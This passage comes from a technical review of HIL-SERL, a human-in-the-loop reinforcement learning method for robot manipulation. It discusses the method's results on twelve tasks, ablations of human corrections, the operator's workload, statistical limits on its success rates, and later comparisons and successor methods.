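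In the RAM task the gripper stays closed, but other tasks require the robot to pick things up. The policy draws its movements from a bell curve, which suits small shifts and rotations. A gripper has only three commands (open, close and stay), and a bell curve represents such a choice poorly. HIL-SERL therefore trains a second Q-function for the gripper alone, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\,Q_{\theta'}(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q_\theta(s',a'))-Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

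Here a is a gripper command, θ is the weights of this second Q-function, and θ′ is a slowly changing copy of them. The main network selects the best next command, and the copy estimates its value. This part needs no policy network because the robot can score all three commands and choose the one with the highest score. With two grippers, there are nine combinations to score. A small penalty on gripper actions discourages unnecessary opening and closing.

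### Results on twelve tasks

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of the twelve tasks below, while the imitation policies had an average success rate of 49.7%. Its average cycle time, the time needed to complete the task once, was 5.4 seconds, compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies.

| Type of task | Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Imitation success (%) | Imitation cycle time (s) | HIL-SERL cycle time (s) |
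|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise, one arm | RAM insertion | 1.5 | 29 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Precise, one arm | Solid-state drive | 1 | 79 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Precise, one arm | USB pick-up and insertion | 2.5 | 26 | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Precise, one arm | Cable clipping | 1.25 | 95 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Two arms | IKEA shelf, side panel 1 | 2 | 77 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Two arms | IKEA shelf, side panel 2 | 1.75 | 79 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
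| Two arms | IKEA shelf, top panel | 1 | 35 | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Two arms | Car dashboard | 2 | 41 | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Two arms | Object handover | 2.5 | 79 | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Two arms | Timing belt | 6 | 2 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Fast motion | Jenga whipping | 1.25 | 8 | – | – |
| Fast motion | Object flipping | 1 | 46 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

For the first ten tasks, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, which copies the human's corrections. The team gave it the same number of episodes as HIL-SERL and aimed for a similar number of interventions. For Jenga whipping and object flipping, where intervening is difficult, the team compared HIL-SERL with plain behavioural cloning on 50 and 200 demonstrations. Without those two tasks, the imitation average rises to 54.2%.

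HIL-SERL's advantage in success rate over imitating human corrections varied widely by task. For clipping a cable, imitation worked almost as well. HIL-SERL raised success by five percentage points and mainly saved time. Imitation failed almost completely on the timing belt, where two arms have to thread a loose belt over two pulleys while adjusting a tensioner. On the dashboard task, where the arms have to pick up a panel together, turn it and align several pins, HIL-SERL raised success from 41% to 100% and more than halved the cycle time. The paper calls most of HIL-SERL's cycle times superhuman, but this table compares them with those of imitation policies, which does not test that claim directly.

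The paper's headline training time of 1 to 2.5 hours excludes the timing belt task, which took 6 hours and 108,000 transitions, more than three times as many transitions as RAM insertion.

In the Jenga whipping task, the robot uses a whip to knock one block out of a tower without toppling it. Since each attempt lasts only two seconds, the team used 30 demonstrations and no live corrections. A person, rather than a classifier, scored each attempt at the end. At 20 steps per attempt, the 10,000 transitions amount to about 500 attempts. The result shows that the learning algorithm works on very different motions, but it is not evidence that corrections help.

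The team also assembled the whole IKEA shelf by running the three panel policies in sequence, with programmed motions in between. Each policy had up to two tries. HIL-SERL completed the shelf in 10 of 10 trials and the imitation policies in 1 of 10. If attempts were independent, the imitation policies' success rates on the separate panels would imply a completion rate of 21% with one try per panel and 52% with two. The actual rate was lower, perhaps because errors carried over from one panel to the next, or because the team varied the grasp by a centimetre.

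*Science Robotics* published the peer-reviewed version in August 2025. Its abstract repeats the main claims of double the success rate, 1.8 times the speed, and 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

### How much the corrections contribute

To measure the effect of corrections, the team trained HIL-SERL without them on three tasks, using 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. They also trained it without any human data and compared HIL-SERL with other methods.

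| Method | Human data | RAM insertion (%) | Car dashboard (%) | Object flipping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Standard setup | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| HIL-SERL without corrections | 200 demonstrations | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| HIL-SERL without human data | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HG-DAgger | Demonstrations and corrections | 29 | 41 | – |
| Behavioural cloning | 200 demonstrations | 12 | 35 | 46 |
| Diffusion Policy | 200 demonstrations | 27 | 18 | 56 |
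| IBRL | 200 demonstrations | 75 | 0 | 95 |
| Residual RL | 200 demonstrations | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| DAPG | 200 demonstrations | 8 | 18 | 72 |

Corrections made no difference to success at flipping an object in a pan. A fairly fixed motion works for this task, and the demonstrations evidently gave the learner enough to start from. The learner still needed practice, since behavioural cloning did no better with more demonstrations, reaching 47% success with 20 and 46% with 200.

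On the dashboard task, the policy succeeded in every trial when trained with corrections and in none when trained without them. Attempts can last 200 steps, and a mistake at any stage can prevent the reward. Corrections start in the states that the policy's own errors lead to, which is probably why 200 demonstrations could not replace them. Precision alone does not make corrections necessary, since SERL inserted its circuit-board component in 100 of 100 trials without them.

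Only the combination of human corrections and reinforcement learning reached 100% success on both RAM insertion and the dashboard task. Imitating the corrections with HG-DAgger succeeded 29% of the time on RAM insertion and 41% on the dashboard, while reinforcement learning without corrections succeeded 48% and 0% of the time.

Of the other methods, Diffusion Policy copies the demonstrations with a more flexible model than ordinary behavioural cloning. IBRL combines an imitation policy with one trained by reinforcement learning, and residual RL learns adjustments to an imitation policy. DAPG uses reinforcement learning but pulls the policy towards the demonstrated actions. Luo and colleagues argue that these methods depend too heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. They credit HIL-SERL's success to an off-policy algorithm that can use human data without having to stay close to it.

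The team's results suggest that the corrections mattered more. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, HIL-SERL averaged 49% across the three tasks, below IBRL's 57%. HIL-SERL did better than IBRL only with corrections, which the team did not give to IBRL, residual RL or DAPG. The experiments therefore do not show whether IBRL would also have reached 100% with the same corrections.

### Disturbances during a task

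The team also disturbed the robots and objects while the trained policies ran. They moved the motherboard during RAM insertion, and the policy still inserted the card. When they forced the grippers open during the dashboard and handover tasks, the arms grasped the object again. The USB policy released a badly held connector and picked it up in a better position, and the timing-belt policy handled changes when someone moved or bent the belt.

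These were video demonstrations without success counts, so they show that recovery is possible but not how often it works. The starting conditions in the main tests also varied little, with a range of 2 centimetres for the dashboard and no deliberate variation for the handover task. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary conditions extensively or test the policies in unstructured environments.

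The HIL-SERL paper attributes the recoveries to the robot's own exploration during training, but some of the behaviour may reflect what the operator chose to have the robot practise. In the HIL-SERL walkthrough, an operator who wants the policy to recover from dropping the USB connector can take over, cause the drop, and then let the policy practise from there. The walkthrough recommends this for raising a policy from 97% to 100%, because the remaining mistakes otherwise happen too rarely for the policy to learn from them.

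### The funnel of visited states

To explain the high success rates, Luo and colleagues mapped where the gripper went during training on RAM insertion. Its positions were scattered at first but over time formed a funnel, wide around the starting positions and narrow near the slot. They argue that the policy can return to the successful path after an error because it has repeatedly visited the states around that path and learned from both successes and failures there. Under HG-DAgger, the visited positions were more spread out and the funnel was less distinct.

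They also measured how much the choice of action matters in each state, according to the Q-function. They added random noise ε to the policy's action and calculated the variance of the resulting Q-values:

$$\text{Var}[Q(s,a)]=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim U[-c,c]}\Big[\big(Q(s,a+\epsilon)-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim U[-c,c]}[Q(s,a+\epsilon)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Actions range from −1 to 1, and the noise was between −0.2 and 0.2, with 100 random samples per state. A high variance means that a small change in the action greatly changes the expected reward. As training progressed, both the Q-values and the variance rose for states inside the funnel. The team concluded that the policy had learned which actions mattered and was making that region more robust.

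This evidence is descriptive and comes from one task. Any policy that reliably brings the card from varied starting points to one slot will produce something like a funnel, so the shape could be a result of reliability rather than its cause. The variance also depends on the scale of the Q-values, since doubling every Q-value quadruples the variance without changing the actions' relative merits. Some of the increase may therefore just reflect the higher values that come with more frequent success. A more direct test would be to place the gripper at different distances from the usual path and measure how often each policy recovers.

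## What the human does, and what the success rates show

HIL-SERL's trained policies work without help, but people do several jobs to get them there. The three systems divide those jobs differently.

| Job | SERL | RLIF on the real arm | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define success | Position rule or labelled images | Not needed | Labelled images, or a person's score for Jenga whipping |
| Demonstrate | 20 demonstrations | 5 imperfect demonstrations | 20–30 demonstrations |
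| Reset the scene | Robot | Robot returns to its start | Robot or person, depending on the task |
| Correct the policy | No | Yes | Yes, except in Jenga whipping |
| Penalise by intervening | No | Yes | No |
| Prevent damage | Force limit | Operator can take over | Force limit in most tasks, and operator can take over |

In five of HIL-SERL's twelve tasks, including the car dashboard and the timing belt, a person puts the parts back after each attempt. The timing-belt run produced 108,000 transitions in attempts of at most 200 steps, so someone reset the belt at least 540 times in six hours, or about once every 40 seconds. The intervention rate excludes these resets, so it can fall to zero while a person is still resetting the belt.

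The human may also need to keep defining success throughout training. According to *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, a reward classifier that is 95% precise beforehand can still make many errors once the robot starts to practise. In SiLRI, the system introduced in that paper, the operator corrects the classifier's labels with a foot pedal and the software retrains the classifier.

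### Preventing damage

SERL's force limit works automatically and faster than any person could react. HIL-SERL uses the same limit in ten of its tasks. In Jenga whipping and object flipping, the policy commands forces directly instead of target positions, so the limit does not apply.

An arm that presses gently can still drop a memory card or sweep a part off the table, and the operator has to prevent that. Liu and colleagues, who built AutoSERL, analysed when HIL-SERL needs a human. One case was ordinary exploration near obstacles, where the robot may hit something or get stuck. In another, a wrong Q-value kept driving the arm away from its target, which wastes time but is not necessarily dangerous. The operator uses the same 3D mouse in both cases, so a count of interventions does not show how many prevented damage.

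### Supervision ends with training

Human supervision is part of HIL-SERL's training method, and the operator's corrections become shorter and rarer as training proceeds. Luo and colleagues then measure success in separate trials of the trained policy. The operator no longer provides protection during these trials, which leaves the force limit as the main safeguard.

A falling intervention rate is weaker evidence of progress than it seems, because the operator decides when to intervene and, under the training procedure, is supposed to do so less over time. The rate would fall in a similar way if the operator became tired or too trusting.

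The success curves from training are also hard to interpret because they include attempts in which a person helped. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this for HG-DAgger, and they think its true success rate is lower than its curve. SiLRI's training curves, by contrast, count an attempt as a success only if the robot finished it without help. The trials after training are better evidence for HIL-SERL than either of its training curves.

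### Costs and risks the papers do not measure

None of the three papers reports the total hours of human work. The training times for HIL-SERL's twelve tasks add up to almost 24 hours, including resets and pauses. That total excludes the time spent setting up hardware, recording demonstrations and labelling images, and it does not separate the time an operator spent steering from the time spent watching.

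*UniIntervene*, a later paper from June 2026, used HIL-SERL to train a UR7e arm on five tasks and recorded whether the human was in control at each step. Over three training runs, the human controlled 34.3% of the steps. At that rate, the operator in the RAM insertion run would have steered for about 18 of its 53 minutes of motion.

Luo and colleagues call the training process largely autonomous, while Liu and colleagues say it needs continuous human intervention and is labour-intensive. These descriptions could both be accurate, because the robot may well move by itself for most of the run, but someone has to watch all of it to know when to step in.

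The operator can be in control for a much larger share of the time when training is short. *BEE* (2026) gave HIL-SERL the same small amount of robot data as its own method, and found that HIL-SERL made no progress unless the operator held control for almost all of each episode throughout training.

The papers also give little information about the operator's skill and attention, and they do not compare operators. Two later studies suggest that these matter. For *Q-OIL*, eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 transitions. People controlled the robot in about a fifth of those transitions. Their corrections were further from the best available actions than human demonstrations were. They also sometimes corrected the robot towards a different solution from the one it was learning, such as grasping an object from the left when it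 was learning to grasp it from the right.

The SiLRI team compared one skilled and one unskilled operator on a task of pushing a T-shaped block. The skilled operator took 99 steps on average and the unskilled one 125. After an hour of training, SiLRI succeeded about 74% of the time, with little difference between the two operators. HG-DAgger averaged 63%, but the lower end of its confidence range was 40%. This fits the argument that reinforcement learning depends less on good corrections than imitation does. However, the comparison had only one person at each skill level and did not include HIL-SERL.

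The results also don't show how often training came close to causing damage. Luo and colleagues report that the computer started up after the robot had assembled its parts, and they take this as evidence that training did not harm the delicate components. But they give no counts of dropped parts, hard collisions or occasions when the operator stepped in just in time.

In the RLIF paper, Luo and colleagues write that running a policy under expert oversight may be safer in practice, as with a safety driver in a self-driving car, but that the safety of learning through online exploration needs further study.

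### What the trial counts support

A perfect score leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Result with no failures | Trials | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each SERL task and each of HIL-SERL's twelve tasks | 100 | 3% |
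| RLIF, peg insertion | 20 | 14% |
| HIL-SERL, whole IKEA shelf | 10 | 26% |

For RLIF's cloth unfolding, with one failure in 20 trials, the limit is about 22%.

HIL-SERL's policies completed 1,200 trials across twelve tasks without a failure, which limits their average failure rate to about 0.25%. This is strong evidence that they are reliable under the conditions tested, although the failure rate on any one task could be higher.

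The difference between a 0% and a 3% failure rate matters when tasks follow one another. If each of the four motherboard steps failed 3% of the time, about 11% of complete assemblies would fail. The team chained the four steps and filmed the result, but gave no success count for the whole sequence.

These limits assume independent trials, but trials that share the same parts and lighting are not entirely independent. The limits also apply only to the policy the team tested. A hundred successful insertions do not show how often a new training run, perhaps with a different operator, would produce an equally good policy.

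The most important limit is that the success rates hold only for similar starting conditions. In nine of HIL-SERL's tasks, the starting position was deliberately varied by between 2 and 8 centimetres, with rotations of at most 10 degrees. The settings for object handover, Jenga whipping and object flipping list no deliberate variation. Luo and colleagues suggest training for longer with more variation, and using vision models pretrained on more diverse images, to make the policies work in more varied conditions. They say it is uncertain whether the method extends to much longer tasks.

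### Comparisons with human skill

In The Robot Report, Luo recalled trying the Jenga task with a whip himself and having a 0% success rate. He expected the robot to outperform even a skilled person because it has no muscles to tire, but the HIL-SERL paper does not test the robot against a skilled human.

Luo's remark also gives no information about the value of live corrections. The Jenga task used none, although heise's *Jenga whips* describes a person repeatedly correcting the robot early in training.

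The SiLRI team compared its trained policies with a human more directly, using the time the operator took in 20 demonstrations as the standard. The policies were faster than the operator at inserting a USB plug and closing a bin. But the operator was using a remote-control device, which makes precise movements slow, so a person using their own hands would be harder to beat.

### Tests by other groups

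Several groups have used HIL-SERL as a baseline. One of them, at Stanford, includes Perry Dong, joint first author of the RLIF paper. Its paper *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) compares HIL-SERL with a system that starts from a large pretrained robot model. The table gives average success rates from three comparisons with HIL-SERL.

| Comparison | Tasks | HIL-SERL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
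| *UniIntervene* | 5 | 81% | 88% |
| SiLRI | 4, with 15 trials each | 42% | 88% |
| Dong and colleagues | 4, with 30 trials each | 18% | 100% |

None of these groups repeated the original tasks, so their results do not contradict the original scores. They do show that HIL-SERL's near-perfect success rates don't always carry over to other tasks, wider starting conditions or shorter training.

The SiLRI team moved objects by up to 30 centimetres along each axis and did not restrict the gripper's rotation. HIL-SERL closed a bin in 14 of 15 trials, picked up a spoon in 7, pushed a T-shaped block into place in 4 and never hung up a decorative knot. It reached about 90% success at opening a cabinet after roughly 35 minutes of training, 20 minutes later than SiLRI.

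The same team also counted recoveries, which the original HIL-SERL paper showed only on video. When someone moved the bin as the gripper approached its lid, HIL-SERL's successes fell from 14 to 5 out of 15, and SiLRI's fell from 15 to 14. SiLRI trains the policy to stay closer to the human's actions in states where people act consistently, and relies more on the Q-function where they don't.

In the Stanford experiments, HIL-SERL flipped a toy egg in 13 of 30 trials, inserted a flower in a bottle in 8, potted a pool ball in 1 and never picked up a cube. Dong and colleagues attribute these low success rates mainly to the wide range of starting positions. The short training time also contributed. Each task had 14 to 18 minutes of robot data, or about 8,000 to 11,000 steps, compared with 25,000 steps for HIL-SERL's original object-flipping policy.

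With additional data, HIL-SERL picked up the cube in 27 of 30 trials and potted the ball in 13. The cube result supports Luo and colleagues' view that the robot can handle more variation with longer training. The pool shot remained difficult, and Dong and colleagues think the learning algorithm had too few samples to find such a precise stroke.

*Q-OIL* also reports a comparison in which four people intervened on two simulated tasks. Neither HIL-SERL's method nor RLIF learned within the allotted steps.

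All these comparisons come from teams promoting a new method, who may have tuned it more carefully than the baseline. Human help could also bias the results, because an operator who knows which method is running and expects it to succeed may correct it at better moments.

HIL-SERL has spread beyond research groups. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI software, includes a version in its LeRobot robotics library. The company's *HIL-SERL Real Robot Training Workflow Guide* says users can train a policy on a real robot in a few hours, and gives correcting unsafe behaviour as one reason to intervene. Its *Train RL in Simulation* describes simulated environments where users can practise intervening before they risk hardware.

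In *Learnings from deploying Human in the Loop Reinforcement Learning (HIL-SERL) on SO-101*, the user indraneelpatil describes trying the software with a low-cost arm, and praises the software's design but notes that every task requires training from scratch.

### Changing what an intervention teaches

Some successors keep the human and change how the learner uses the corrections. *Q-OIL* does almost the reverse of RLIF. Where RLIF penalises the action before a takeover, *Q-OIL* adds a bonus b to the human's actions after it. If the learner simply added the bonus to the reward, the value would spread backwards and make the mistake that caused the takeover look good. The method therefore trains two Q-functions with different targets:

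$$\text{Task target}=r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$\text{Optimistic target}=r+b+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The policy follows the optimistic Q-function, but the training targets for both Q-functions take their future value from the task Q-function, which never includes the bonus. The bonus therefore applies only to the human's actions and isn't passed back to earlier steps. As interventions become rarer, bonus steps make up a smaller share of the training data and the two Q-functions converge.

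On three real-robot tasks, this method raised success by 10 to 50% over the other methods tested and needed almost 30% less human effort. In simulation, large bonuses hurt performance when the team stopped separating the two Q-functions, which is consistent with the argument.

*UniIntervene* adds an automated intervention agent to HIL-SERL, which cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6% and raised average success from 81% to 88%.

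### Starting from a pretrained robot model

Luo and colleagues expected pretraining to shorten HIL-SERL's training, and much of the later work has used pretrained vision-language-action models (VLAs). These large networks, trained on demonstrations of many tasks, turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions.

The Stanford system first trains its VLA on demonstrations until it succeeds about 40% of the time or more. During practice, the VLA proposes several actions aᵢ, and a small second policy suggests a limited adjustment âᵢ to each. The robot takes whichever original or adjusted action has the highest Q-value:

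$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in\bigcup_i\{a_i,\;a_i+\hat a_i\}}Q_\phi(s,a)$$

The robot therefore starts from sensible movements, and reinforcement learning only has to choose among and refine them. A person still corrects the robot with a 3D mouse, mostly early in training, and resets the scene between attempts. The system succeeded in all 30 trials on each of eight tasks, after an average of 19 minutes of robot data per task. By the calculation above, the upper limit on each task's failure rate is 9.5%, about three times the limit for HIL-SERL's tasks.

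Levine has also moved in this direction. He co-authored π*0.6, a 2025 model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Dong and colleagues describe it as applying reinforcement learning to a VLA offline, on data collected beforehand. He also co-authored *RL Token* (2026), which trains a small policy on top of a VLA and still uses live corrections. According to *BEE*, when a person intervenes, their action replaces the VLA's proposed action in the stored data.

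Even with both pretraining and human corrections, robots do not yet perform difficult tasks reliably. The *Q-OIL* team applied its method to a vision-language-action model (VLA) controlling two arms. The robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 trials and poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of 10 trials. A comparison method that also combined imitation with reinforcement learning succeeded 0% and 30% of the time, respectively.
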